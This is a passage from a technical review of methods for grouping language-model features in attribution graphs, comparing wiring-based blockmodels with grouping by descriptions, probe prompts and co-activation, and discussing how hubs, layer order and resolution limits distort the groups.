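Arora and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment with Qwen3 32B, a model about four times as large. The circuit was cleaner, and removing a group tended to have either a very large effect or almost none. For the Dallas question, they report 16 groups, and removing any one of 14 of them left the probability of "Austin" above 99 per cent. Removing the group "Austin Dallas capital" cut it to 2.6 per cent, and the model mostly produced single characters that could begin another name. Removing a broad group for state capitals cut it to 1.0 per cent, and the most likely next token was the formatting mark that ends bold text, at 59.8 per cent, rather than "Texas".

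ADAG also finds influential groups in a second model, Qwen3 32B, including one for capitals in general and one for this particular city and state. It is less clear that these are the same families as in Llama, because removing the general capitals group had a different effect in Qwen. The paper has no hand-made groups for Qwen to compare them with.

The addition task gave a more mixed result. Arora and colleagues traced Llama on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and divided the neurons into 256 groups. Many groups have an obvious pattern. One is active mainly when the answer is near 40 or 140, and another when the answer is even. These patterns resemble the simple rules that earlier research found this model combines to add numbers.

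However, no group changed the model's answer to 18 + 24, whether the researchers set its neurons to zero or doubled their activation. The largest effect came from removing a group labelled "correct large addition", which still left the correct answer, 42, at 70.3 per cent. Removing the group for sums near 42 left it at 93.8 per cent. (ADAG's groups had much larger effects in a separate experiment on harmful medical advice.)

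The addition groups could still be right, because the model may manage without any one group if several contribute to the same answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of redundancy among six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. With the rest of the MLP computation in their six layers almost entirely switched off, removing any one of the six neurons hardly changed the prediction, but removing all of them changed it greatly. If ADAG's addition groups back each other up in the same way, researchers would have to remove several at once to see what they do.

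Shilov and colleagues also tried to recover an arithmetic family that other researchers had already identified, a set of 28 neurons in layer 18 that the model uses for addition. They ranked the layer's neurons by their average influence on addition prompts, and 17 of the 28 were in the top 40. For sums involving weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 relevant neurons. *ADAG* gives no overlap figures like these, but the figures test a ranking on prompts that people had already sorted by task, not a method of grouping. The paper forms its groups in a separate step, which ignores wiring and links two neurons if they are often influential on the same prompts. That step found a group of eight neurons for addition in layers 18 and 19.

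## Does wiring add anything to grouping by meaning or by joint activity?

ADAG's group of neurons for saying a capital behaves much like a group that people had found by hand, but finding it may not have required the wiring. A language model might have grouped the same neurons by reading a description of each, and so might a program that recorded which neurons are active at the same time. Researchers have tried grouping by descriptions, by responses to test prompts and by joint activity, and all three work fairly well on simple factual questions. It is less clear whether grouping by wiring would do better on the same features.

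### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe and group the features in a pruned attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, GPT-5 mini reads five texts that strongly activate it, along with the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description. GPT-5 mini then groups the descriptions in three rounds. First it names groups among the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. Processing a graph of about 585 features costs around 60 cents.

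The researchers compared these groups with human ones on 15 annotated graphs, using two tests. Both tests start with a language model writing a description of the whole group from its members' descriptions. In feature detection, a model must then pick which of ten feature descriptions belongs to the group. In text detection, it must pick which five of ten texts activate a member.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
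|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The large gap in feature detection is weak evidence that the language model's groups are better. The language model formed its groups from feature descriptions, and the test mostly measures whether the descriptions in a group resemble each other. A person who grouped two features because of their shared edges would lose points if the descriptions differed. The wrong answers in the test also come from features that the annotator left ungrouped, so some wrong answers for a human "Texas" group may be Texas features that the annotator didn't include. Text detection depends less directly on the descriptions, and on that test the human groups and the top-50 groups are level.

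The evidence from questions about capitals is stronger. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions, half about US states and half about countries, and looked for a group of features that represented the intermediate step, such as Texas. The language model formed such a group for 97 questions. For two of the other three, it missed features that were there, and for the third, the pruned graph contained no such feature. Switching the group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it. However, the task suits the method because "Texas" is easy to describe.

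The results on arithmetic were much worse. Earlier research had found that models add numbers along two routes, one for exact single-digit sums and one for the rough size of the answer. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of the language model's 1,885 groups were named after any arithmetic mechanism, while 1,228 were named after surface tokens, such as a digit or the plus sign. The feature detection score was still 87 per cent on a sample of 20 of these graphs. A high score therefore shows that a group's members have similar descriptions, but not that the group has a role in the computation. Wiring may have an advantage here. Arora and colleagues found addition groups with patterns such as even answers, though this was in a different model and steering had little effect.

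Descriptions can also be wrong. When other researchers collected features that affected Gemma's answers about Spain, none of the features' published descriptions mentioned Spain.

### Grouping features by their response to probes

A feature's role on one prompt can be clearer from its behaviour on similar prompts. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 probe-prompting paper, uses a language model to write four or five variations on the original prompt. It records where each feature is most active, then uses fixed rules to give the feature a role and a name. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature looked like a detector for the word "is". On the variations it was most active on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "say capital". In the Dallas graph, the rules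 put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The features come from the attribution graph, but the rules don't use the graph's edges to group them.

Birardi and Paulo test the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. They reverse the features for one state, amplify those for a second, and count a success if the model names the second state's capital. The 50 states give 2,450 ordered pairs. They run the same test on fictional characters and their authors, companies and their founders, and painters and their first names.

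They also ran two controls. The first used random features from outside the groups, with the same number in each layer. The second used just enough of the most influential features in the graph to match the groups' combined influence.

| Questions | Probe-based groups | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
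| Founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These controls matter because it is easy to remove an answer. At the default settings, random features suppressed the original capital in 83.4 per cent of trials, compared with 92.8 per cent for the labelled groups. On the other three kinds of question, random features suppressed the original answer more often than the groups did. A steering test that only shows the correct answer disappearing is therefore weak evidence that the features belong together. Producing a particular new answer is harder, because the amplified features have to carry information about it. The influence-matched control also makes it unlikely that just any set of influential features would produce that answer.

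The figure of 72.8 per cent is the most favourable one because, for each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups, searched for a good steering strength, and kept the best result. With all three kinds of group and a fixed strength, the success rate was 31.4 per cent. The influence-matched control had the strength search but only one set of features per pair, so the closest comparison is with all three kinds of group plus the search. That combination succeeded 43.1 per cent of the time, about ten times the control's 4.2 per cent.

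For the random-feature baseline on capitals, the paper reports a success rate of 4.6 per cent before any search and 0.7 per cent after taking the best of several attempts, although taking the best should not lower the rate. Both figures are far below the groups' rate. The evidence for paintings is much weaker. On the 56 painting pairs with an influence-matched result, the groups succeeded in 16.1 per cent and the control in 7.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

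Birardi and Paulo could compare their groups with human-made ones only on the Dallas graph. They tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the probe-based groups and 38 with the human-made groups, so neither was clearly better. But the human-made groups required amplifying only 4 features per attempt on average, compared with about 97 for the probe-based groups. When the researchers kept the human-picked features but shuffled their group labels, no swap worked, so the grouping matters as well as the choice of features.

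Such a comparison can easily go wrong. An early version of one control used the automatic group labels for the most influential features, which also gave them seven attempts per pair. They succeeded for 63 to 82 per cent of the states. Without the labels and the extra attempts, the same features succeeded for 2 to 12 per cent.

Grouping by probes names groups after their content, which is a disadvantage when looking for feature families. The Dallas graph and a similar one for Oakland share 148 features. Of these, 15 belong to "say Austin" in the first graph and "say Sacramento" in the second. These features probably help the model name whichever state capital fits the question. A method that compares roles across prompts could assign them a single role, whereas grouping by probes gives them two different labels.

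### Grouping features that are active together

Grouping features by joint activity requires no descriptions or specially written prompts. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a model's activations rather than to imitate an MLP. In each layer of Gemma 2 2B, they keep every feature that is among the five most active at some token. They link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlate above 0.9. They then remove features that are active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text and treat each connected set of the remaining features as a module.

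This is a fairly loose test on a single prompt. If two features are active only on the word "China", their correlation is 1, whether or not one influences the other. The modules nevertheless recur across prompts. The researchers found identical modules for China from questions about its capital and its currency.

Steering the modules also changes answers in predictable ways. Deng and colleagues could make the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria by suppressing the China module and amplifying the Nigeria one. Swaps between countries worked in 96 per cent of cases. Swaps between relations, such as capital and currency, worked in 93 per cent, and changing both at once worked in 90 per cent. On a second task, translating words into other languages, the three figures were 75, 98 and 64 per cent.

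The method did badly on transformations of verbs, where the figures fell to 48, 23 and 19 per cent. Switching to the synonym, antonym or past tense of a verb never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model handles these relations mainly in its attention heads. The method also did poorly on transcoder features, where switching languages succeeded about 27 per cent of the time, even after they lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7.

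On the country questions, steering only the most influential feature of each module gave 83, 83 and 75 per cent. So the other members add something, but this doesn't show that joint activity is the best way to choose them. The researchers also selected and sometimes combined modules by hand, using criteria that varied between tasks.

Other work has used joint activity mainly to map topics. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) linked features that occur in the same sentences, and the resulting graph lined up with the chapters of a textbook. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) drew hierarchies of food and music features from activity on about 90 million rows of text, although the 66 features displayed were picked by hand. But features can share a topic without sharing a role. For example, a passage about Austin will activate features for Texas,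 cities and government, which can have different roles.

A further problem is that two features can be active together because a third drives both. Conditional-dependence graphs try to remove these indirect links. As *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) explains, a missing edge in such a graph means that two variables have no linear dependence once all the others are known. For three features A, B and C, the remaining correlation between A and C is

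r(A, C given B) = (r(A, C) − r(A, B) r(B, C)) / √((1 − r(A, B)²)(1 − r(B, C)²))

If features A and B have a correlation of 0.8, B and C also 0.8, and A and C 0.64, the partial correlation between A and C given B is zero. A co-activation graph might link A and C, but a conditional-dependence graph would not.

With thousands of features, researchers can instead predict each feature's activity from all the others and penalise every predictor they use. This forces most coefficients to zero, and the rest become edges. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) shows that this procedure recovers the right edges if the true graph is sparse and certain other conditions hold. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026 workshop paper) adapts it to sparse autoencoder features. The resulting graphs were stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods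 contained features with related meanings. Neither raw correlations nor decoder similarity explained the graphs well.

That makes conditional dependence a stronger alternative to wiring than plain co-activation is. But its edges have no direction, so they can't show which feature influences which, and the paper's abstract mentions no steering tests. Any method that groups jointly active features will also miss a family like "say during", whose members are active on different prompts.

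### Wiring against joint activity in an image model

The closest published comparison comes from image generation. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, a text-to-image model. The model often draws things in their usual colour even when the prompt asks for another, so a request for a white stop sign may produce a red one. They tried to correct this by reversing a feature for red and three companion features. They used the same red feature each time and changed only how they chose the companions.

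For each method they made 240 images from eight prompts, and an annotator judged them without knowing which method had produced them.

| Choice of companions | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Picked from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

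Reversing the red feature alone gave the requested colour in 56.2 per cent of images. The graph produced the right colour more often than joint activity did, but the difference is not statistically significant. The companion features it selected did less damage to the object, although the difference was smaller when a vision-language model judged the same images. On two other image models, the graph did better on both measures. For FLUX.1 dev, it corrected the colour in 81.9 per cent of the images that had shown the problem, compared with 62.7 per cent for joint activity, and destroyed the object in 7.2 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent.

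The design is good in that every method changed four features, drew its companions from the same pool and used the same steering strength. But the experiment gives only indirect evidence about feature families, because each method chose three companions for one target, whereas a blockmodel has to sort all the features. The researchers also picked the graph's companions by hand, looking for features associated with red objects, so the choice used meaning as well as wiring. Those companions had already worked on three of the eight prompts.

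Wiring has a clearer advantage where one feature inhibits another. Mazur and colleagues found a feature that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges to cat features. Grouping by joint activity would probably put it with the ordinary dog features. Reversing only the dog features turned the dog into a cat in 1 of 36 images, but reversing the inhibiting feature as well worked in 13. The second test also used different steering strengths, so the inhibiting feature may not account for the whole difference. Neither the feature's activity nor a description of the texts that activate it would have revealed its negative edges.

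### What would a fair comparison need?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared groups based on wiring with groups based on meaning or joint activity for the same language model features. Birardi and Paulo used random and influence-matched features as baselines because, they say, there is no standard method for clustering features. Their swap test would work with any grouping, including one from a blockmodel.

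A fair test would give every method the same pruned graphs, steering strengths, and number of attempts. It would also require groups of similar size, since amplifying 97 features is a very different intervention from amplifying 4. Blockmodel groups come without names, so the researchers would need a common rule for choosing which group to steer.

Wiring and joint activity are likely to overlap, because an edge's weight depends partly on its source's activation, so features with similar ties will often be active together. To separate the two, researchers could take pairs of features with equally similar activity and check whether the pairs that also share ties have more similar effects under steering. If they don't, wiring adds little beyond joint activity.

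A statistical test could show whether groups based on meaning match the wiring, without any steering. Mangold and Roth (2023), in *Quantifying metadata relevance to network block structure using description length*, take any set of labels on a network's nodes and treat it as a partition. They calculate

Δ = D(labels) − D(best partition)

where D is the description length, the information needed to state a blockmodel and then the network given that model. A value near zero means that the labels explain the ties almost as well as the best partition the program can find. Mangold and Roth also shuffle the labels many times, to check that the real ones fit better than chance. For an attribution graph, the labels could come from descriptions, from probes or from co-activation modules.

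This is better than measuring how much the labels overlap with the best partition, because a network can have several good partitions, as the karate club did. Features might divide both by topic and by role, for example. If labels from descriptions and groups from wiring both fit the graph well but differ, the wiring probably contains information that isn't in the descriptions.

### Combining wiring with other information

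Researchers don't have to choose only one source. Newman and Clauset (2015), in *Structure and inference in annotated networks*, extend the stochastic block model so that a node's label affects its chance of belonging to each group. In their model,

P(node u is in group s) = γ(s, x(u))

P(edge between u and v) = d(u) d(v) θ(s, t)

where x(u) is the label of node u, d(u) is its number of ties, and s and t are the groups of u and v. The program learns γ from the network along with the groups. If the labels have nothing to do with the ties, γ comes out the same for every label and the labels have no influence.

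This could help with features that have lost edges to pruning. In the toy graph, T2 became equally similar to T1 and C1 when it lost its edge from "Dallas". Suppose T2's remaining ties fit both groups equally well, but its description mentions Texas, and 90 per cent of features with such descriptions belong to the Texas group. The model would then put T2 in that group with probability 0.9.

Newman and Clauset tested the method on artificial networks of 10,000 nodes in two equal groups, with eight ties per node on average. When fewer than about 5.4 of those ties are inside a node's own group, no method can detect the groups from the ties alone. Far below that threshold, their method classified nodes about as accurately as the labels alone, and just below it the method was more accurate than the labels. These networks came from a blockmodel, so they suited the method, and their ties had no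 direction or weight. An attribution graph would need a version that handles direction and weight.

Labels can also affect which of several good partitions the program finds. In another test, Newman and Clauset built networks with four groups but asked the program for only two, so several divisions were equally good. The program was more likely to return one of these divisions if the labels matched it even weakly. A researcher could use this to look for roles rather than topics, by labelling features according to whether they detect a word, represent a concept or promote an output.

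*Community detection in networks* (2016) describes a related model by Hric and colleagues that puts the labels in a separate layer of the network and estimates the number of groups itself. Neither model needs a label for every node, so a researcher could label only the features with clear descriptions.

A model that used descriptions as labels would need a test that doesn't rely on descriptions. It would probably score well on feature detection for the same reason that Patel and colleagues' groups do, so the swap test would be a better check.

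## How do hubs and layers distort the groups?

A blockmodel can fit an attribution graph well and still return groups that have little to do with what the features do. Some nodes have far more edges than others, and this alone can split the features into one group with many edges and one with few. Every edge also runs forward through the model, which can by itself produce a separate group for each range of layers.

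### Why a plain SBM sorts nodes by degree

An SBM gives all the nodes in a group the same tie probabilities, and therefore the same expected degree. Their actual degrees differ only by chance. In a large, sparse network, the degrees within a group follow a Poisson distribution (Yan, Shalizi and colleagues, 2012, *Model Selection for Degree-corrected Block Models*), whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If a group's expected degree is 16, the standard deviation is 4, and a node with only 4 edges fits poorly even if its edges go to the right groups. Putting high-degree and low-degree nodes into separate groups therefore often improves the fit.

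Karrer and Newman (2010), in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, solve this by giving every node its own expected degree. They work with undirected networks. In a directed version, the expected number of edges from node i in group r to node j in group s is

θ(i) φ(j) ω(r, s)

where θ(i) is node i's share of its group's outgoing edges, φ(j) is node j's share of its group's incoming edges, and ω(r, s) is the expected number of edges from group r to group s. After fitting these values and dropping constants, the scores to maximise without and with degree correction are

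plain = Σ m(r, s) log [ m(r, s) / (n(r) n(s)) ]

corrected = Σ m(r, s) log [ m(r, s) / (κ(r) κ(s)) ]

Here m(r, s) is the number of edges from group r to group s, n(r) is the number of nodes in group r, κ(r) is the total outgoing degree of group r, and κ(s) is the total incoming degree of group s. The two scores differ only in the denominator. The plain score compares the number of edges with the number of node pairs, so two groups of hubs score highly just because hubs have many edges. The corrected score compares the number of edges with the number expected from the degrees alone.

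Suppose two Texas features and two "say a capital" features can feed 20 later features about Texas and 20 about capitals. The strong Texas feature has 12 edges to the Texas targets and 4 to the capital targets, while the weak one has 3 and 1. The two "say a capital" features have the same numbers the other way round. All four send three quarters of their edges to their own subject. With the targets already in their two groups, the four features can be split by family or by strength:

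| Grouping | Plain score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| By family | −50.2 | −142.3 |
| By number of edges | −47.7 | −147.6 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. The plain model groups the two strong features together and the two weak ones together, while the corrected model recovers the families. Under the corrected model, splitting by strength scores exactly the same as putting all four features in one group.

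Karrer and Newman found the same pattern in real networks. They used each model to split the 34-member karate club into two groups. The plain model separated members with many friends from members with few, while the corrected model placed all but one member in the right faction. They also tested both models on a network of 1,222 political blogs, which other researchers had labelled liberal or conservative. They measured agreement with the labels by normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. The corrected model scored 0.72 and the plain model 0.0001.

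The plain model failed to recover the planted groups even when the search started from the right answer, so a poor search didn't cause these failures. This was in artificial networks where nodes had an expected degree of either 10 or 30 and half of the edges followed the planted groups. The corrected model scored above 0.7 on them. It had an advantage there because the networks were generated from it, which wasn't true of the blog network.

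### Which features become hubs?

Edge weights grow with the source's activation, so a very active feature is likely to keep more of its outgoing edges after pruning. Features with a large total influence also tend to keep many edges. Input tokens and outputs can be hubs because the computation starts and ends at them. On the Dallas prompt, most of the computation that survives pruning starts from a few words and ends at "Austin".

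In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured how unevenly features are connected in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov switched off each of 4,065 features in one layer and counted the features it clearly affected in three later layers. The median count was 284 and the maximum was 2,138, and 72 features affected more than 1,000 others. The two largest hubs have quite different labels, one for suppressing gene expression and one for a stage of cell division, but a plain SBM might well group them together. Degrees may be distributed differently in language models, but they would have to be much more even for this problem to disappear.

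To adjust for edge weights as well as edge counts, a researcher could divide each outgoing edge's weight by the source feature's activation, which leaves only the linear effect. This doesn't restore edges that pruning has already removed from weakly active features.

### How similarity methods reduce the effect

Cosine similarity divides by the magnitude of both tie lists, so doubling all of a feature's weights makes no difference. But a higher activation increases only the outgoing weights, so comparing incoming and outgoing ties separately and averaging the results works better. The number of edges still matters. If one feature has 4 edges, another has those 4 plus 12 more, and all the weights are equal, their similarity is only 0.5.

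*Visual Analytics of Neighborhood Attribute Profiles for Exploring Structural Equivalence*, a 2026 study of trade between companies, warns that hubs can look similar to almost every other node under cosine similarity. The warning seems overstated when ties are recorded only as present or absent, because a company with 4 partners then has a similarity of at most 0.1 to a hub with 400. It applies better to raw counts of shared partners.

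More seriously, a hub can make its neighbours look alike. In the original toy graph, T1 and C1 have a similarity of 0.5. If the marker that opens every text also feeds both with a weight of 3, their similarity rises to 0.91, even though the marker has nothing to do with Texas or capitals. Arora and colleagues leave this marker out of their attribution profiles. A researcher could also leave out other tokens that feed nearly everything, or give them less weight.

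Spectral clustering has a similar degree problem, because some nodes have a much higher total similarity to the rest than others do. The unnormalised Laplacian gives good divisions a low score. Setting one node's number to 1 and all the others to 0 gives a score equal to that node's total similarity. Splitting off a node that resembles little else therefore gets a low score, and repeated splits of this kind leave most of the network in one large group. With the normalised Laplacian, the same score is 1 for every node, so splitting off a weakly similar node no longer scores better than splitting off any other. This probably explains why normalisation gave ADAG much more even groups.

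### When being a hub is the role

Degree correction can also remove a difference that matters. Suppose one feature responds to harmful requests in general and receives input from ten features for specific kinds of harm. Another passes on evidence of one kind of harm and receives input from only one of those ten. Both feed the same refusal features. A researcher would probably want them in different groups, because the first combines evidence from many features while the second relays it from one. But if the ten harm features form one group, both features receive all their input from that group and send all their output to the refusal group. They then differ only in their number of inputs, which the corrected model accounts for by degree, so it has no basis for separating them.

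Karrer and Newman accept that groups of high-degree and low-degree nodes can be the true structure, but their model returns such groups only if they explain connections that the degrees don't already predict. For features, a compromise would be to correct only for outgoing degree, which depends heavily on activation. The model could then still separate features that gather evidence from features that relay it, although pruning affects incoming edges too.

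A degree-corrected blockmodel can still tell apart two hubs with the same degree if they send different shares of their edges to each group. *A Path Already Walked* lists a distinction of this kind from network neuroscience, between connector nodes, whose ties spread over many groups, and provincial nodes, whose ties stay mostly within one.

### Testing whether to correct

Yan and colleagues developed a test for choosing between the two models. It measures how much better the corrected model fits. If both models find the same groups, the improvement is approximately

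Λ = Σ k(i) log [ k(i) / k̄(i) ]

where k(i) is the degree of node i and k̄(i) is the average degree in its group. If every node has its group's average degree, Λ is 0. A group of two nodes with degrees of 16 and 4 contributes about 3.9.

The corrected model has an extra parameter for every node, so it always fits at least as well as the plain model, and a positive Λ alone doesn't justify using it. The researcher fits the plain model, generates many networks from it, and calculates Λ for each. If the real network's Λ is far above these values, chance is unlikely to explain the spread of degrees.

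The usual shortcut is a chi-square test, but it fails on sparse networks because each node's parameter has only one relevant observation, the node's degree. With about 700 nodes and an average degree of 3, a test that should wrongly reject the plain model 5 per cent of the time does so at least 95 per cent of the time. An attribution graph of several hundred nodes is small enough to simulate, so there is little reason to use the shortcut.

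The improvement for the political blogs was 330 standard deviations above the average for simulated networks, which clearly favours correction. For the karate club, about 19 per cent of simulated networks improved at least as much. Yan and colleagues therefore advise caution about correcting that network, even though correction recovers the factions. They cite a finding that the plain model labels most members correctly once the instructor and the club president are in different groups. A few nodes can evidently distort the plain model's groups even when the overall spread of degrees is not unusual.

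This test shows whether degrees within the groups vary more than expected by chance, but not whether the variation reflects a role. In the example of features that gather evidence and features that relay it, the test would probably favour degree correction if there were enough of each kind and the plain model had grouped them together. Yan and colleagues also assume an undirected, unweighted network with a known number of groups, so an attribution graph would need an adapted version of the test.

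*The Infinite Degree Corrected Stochastic Block Model* (Herlau, Schmidt and Mørup, 2013) describes a model that learns how much degree correction a network needs, rather than correcting fully or not at all. It corrected strongly for a university's social network and a network of yeast proteins, but hardly at all for a power grid or for games between college football teams. On seven real networks, the models with and without correction predicted hidden edges about equally well. On three of the seven, the uncorrected model used more groups, apparently to absorb differences in degree. Predicting hidden edges may therefore not show which model suits features better either. It seems best to fit both and look closely at any groups that only the uncorrected model separates. If steering those groups has different effects, correction may be hiding a real role.

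### When groups follow layers

The layers of a language model limit which edges can exist. A feature in the first layer can feed any later feature but receives input only from tokens, while a feature in the last layer can receive input from any earlier feature but feeds only outputs. Features that do the same job in different layers can therefore have very different edges.

Take nine features in three layers, with one feature from each of three families in every layer. Each feature feeds every later feature in its own family. Between families there are fewer edges: for any two families, only one of the three possible edges from the first to the second exists. Each pair of layers has 5 edges out of a possible 9, which makes 15 edges in all. Here are the log-likelihoods under the plain SBM if it groups the features by family or by layer:

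| Grouping | Counting every pair of features | Counting only possible edges |
|---|---|---|
| By family | −31.3 | −11.5 |
| By layer | −18.5 | −18.5 |

If the model counts impossible edges as absent, grouping by layer fits far better than grouping by family, because it perfectly explains why no edges run within a layer or backwards. Once the impossible edges are excluded, the layers have nothing left to explain, and the families fit better.

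Researchers sometimes want groups that follow an ordering, such as time. *Large-scale structure of time evolving citation networks* (2007), for instance, groups documents by when later documents cite them, to look for distinct eras. Such groups are a finding there, but in a search for feature families, groups that follow layer order would mostly reproduce the model's architecture.

### Ways to allow for layers

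For similarity methods, the simplest remedy is to compare two features only on partners that both could have. In the example, features in the first two layers could both feed the third layer, so a researcher can compare those edges. Features in the first and third layers share no possible partners among the other features. Features in every layer can connect to tokens and outputs, so researchers can compare ADAG's profiles across layers. However, comparing distant layers this way uses much less of the graph.

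Leaving out impossible edges solves the corresponding problem for an SBM, but only partly, because possible edges also become rarer with distance. In Kendiukhov's experiment, features in layer 5 had about 695,000 clear effects on layer 6, 443,000 on layer 11 and 256,000 on layer 17. A model that expects the same density everywhere could still form groups by depth. A researcher can allow for this by treating the layer as a known attribute and setting

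expected edges from i to j = ω(r, s) · g(layer of i, layer of j)

where g is zero for impossible edges and otherwise reflects how common edges are between those two layers. The groups then have to explain only what the layers don't.

A feature's layer needs its own term like this. Supplying the layer as a label in Newman and Clauset's annotated model would be a mistake, because the model would learn that layers predict groups and become more likely to return groups that match the layers. But even a separate term can remove information about roles. Features that promote a particular output are mostly in late layers, so their depth is part of their role, and adjusting for layer may make them harder to distinguish from other features.

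*Making Communities Show Respect for Order* (Vasiliauskaite and Evans, 2019) takes a stricter approach that never groups two nodes if a path connects them. Among the remaining pairs, it favours nodes that share more neighbours than expected. In artificial citation networks of 5,000 papers, most of the method's groups contained papers from a single field, while groups based only on depth mixed the fields almost evenly. In a real food web, the method grouped sharks, tarpon and grouper because they eat many of the same animals. Applied to features, the ban on paths would break up all three families in the nine-feature example, because their early members feed their later ones. The exact equivalences have the same drawback. The method is better suited to finding the separate steps of one circuit.

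Layer order may matter less for other methods. Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda (2015), in *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs*, adapted modularity to networks whose edges run only one way through a series of layers. On citation networks and similar data, partitions found with ordinary modularity scored almost as well on the adapted measure as partitions optimized for it. This result is reassuring for communities but less so for roles, because a blockmodel can return layers as groups. Modularity would not, since it rewards edges inside groups and a single layer has none.

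### Comparing the groups with randomised graphs

Another check is to randomise the edges, keeping each node's degree and the order of the layers, and refit the same blockmodel. Karrer and Newman (2009), in *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*, give a fast way to do this and list feed-forward neural networks among the networks it covers. In an attribution graph, the method would cut every edge into an outgoing half and an incoming half, then go through the layers in order and join each incoming half to a random unused outgoing half from an earlier layer. Speidel and colleagues use the version in which several nodes can share a layer.

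In the nine-feature example, this procedure always leaves 5 edges between each pair of layers, because the degrees fix that number. If no edge appears twice, grouping by layer scores −18.5 on every randomised graph, the same as on the real one, so the score is not evidence of anything beyond degree and order. Grouping by family does much worse after randomisation. The real graph has 9 edges inside families, while a randomised graph would have about 5 on average if the features in each layer had similar degrees.

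With more than three layers, the procedure can change how many edges run between particular layers, and a method might then beat the randomised graphs just because most real edges join nearby layers. *A Path Already Walked* recommends also keeping the density between each pair of layers. One way is to repeatedly pick two edges that join the same two layers and swap their targets, which keeps every node's incoming and outgoing degree. If the edges have weights, each weight can stay with its source, which also keeps each node's total outgoing weight but not its total incoming weight.

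The choice of randomised graph can change a result. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an artificial network wired like a real brain had an apparent advantage over networks with simple random wiring. The advantage disappeared against five randomised networks that kept the brain wiring's degrees, with three runs on each.

Matching every node's degree in the randomised graphs may not be enough, because hubs with the same number of edges can have very different neighbours. *Hub Neighbor-Degree Diagnostics for Sparse Random Graphs* (2026) gives the example of two students with equally many contacts, one across several classes and the other within a single classroom. If strong features mostly feed other strong features, a blockmodel could beat the randomised graphs for that reason alone. Comparing the average degree of the hubs' neighbours in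 the real and randomised graphs would help detect this.

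## Why can small families disappear?

A method that allows for hubs and layers can still merge a small family into a larger group, even when the edges clearly distinguish it. Most methods score a partition over the whole network, so whether two small groups stay separate can depend on unrelated parts of the network. The size below which real groups merge for this reason is called the resolution limit. This limit is best understood for modularity, the most widely used score for communities.

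### A ring of cliques

Modularity compares the edges inside each group with the number expected by chance, given the nodes' degrees. For an undirected network,

Q = Σ over groups s [ l(s) / L − (d(s) / 2L)² ]

where l(s) is the number of edges inside group s, d(s) is the total degree of its nodes, and L is the number of edges in the network.

Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, tested this score on a network with obvious groups. It has 30 cliques, which are sets of nodes where every pair is linked. Each clique has 5 nodes and 10 internal edges, and a single edge joins it to the next clique in a ring. The network has 330 edges, and each clique has a total degree of 22. Keeping the cliques separate gives

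Q = 30 × [ 10/330 − (22/660)² ] ≈ 0.876

Merging them in neighbouring pairs gives 15 groups with 21 internal edges each:

Q = 15 × [ 21/330 − (44/660)² ] ≈ 0.888

The merged version scores higher, so a program that maximises modularity returns the wrong groups. Two groups with total degrees d₁ and d₂ are expected to share d₁d₂ / 2L edges. For neighbouring cliques, that is 22 × 22 / 660, or about 0.73. They share one edge, more than expected, so merging them raises the score. In a ring of only 20 cliques, the expected number would be 1.1, so the same cliques would stay separate.

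In general, separate cliques of m nodes score higher than pairs only if

m(m − 1) + 2 > number of cliques

For cliques of 5, the limit is 22. Fortunato and Barthélemy also consider two groups of equal size that share one edge and each have one edge to the rest of the network. They show that modularity merges these groups if each has fewer than √(L/2) internal edges. Groups that share more edges can merge at much larger sizes.

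A family of five features has at most 10 internal edges, and √(L/2) exceeds 10 when the network has more than 200 edges. Any connected graph of 585 features has at least 584. Maximizing modularity could therefore merge two families of five even if each were fully connected internally.

The problem also appears in real networks. When Fortunato and Barthélemy searched again inside each group found by maximizing modularity, the 4 groups in a worm's nervous system split into 15, and the 9 groups in a network of yeast genes split into 57. All of the smaller groups still counted as communities under modularity's definition.

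### Blockmodels have a limit too

Blockmodels suit roles better than modularity does, but they can also miss small groups. Peixoto fitted an SBM to 64 cliques of 10 nodes with no edges between them. The partition with the shortest description length had 32 groups of two cliques each. This is strange, because a model with those 32 groups would almost never generate a network in which every group splits into two unconnected halves.

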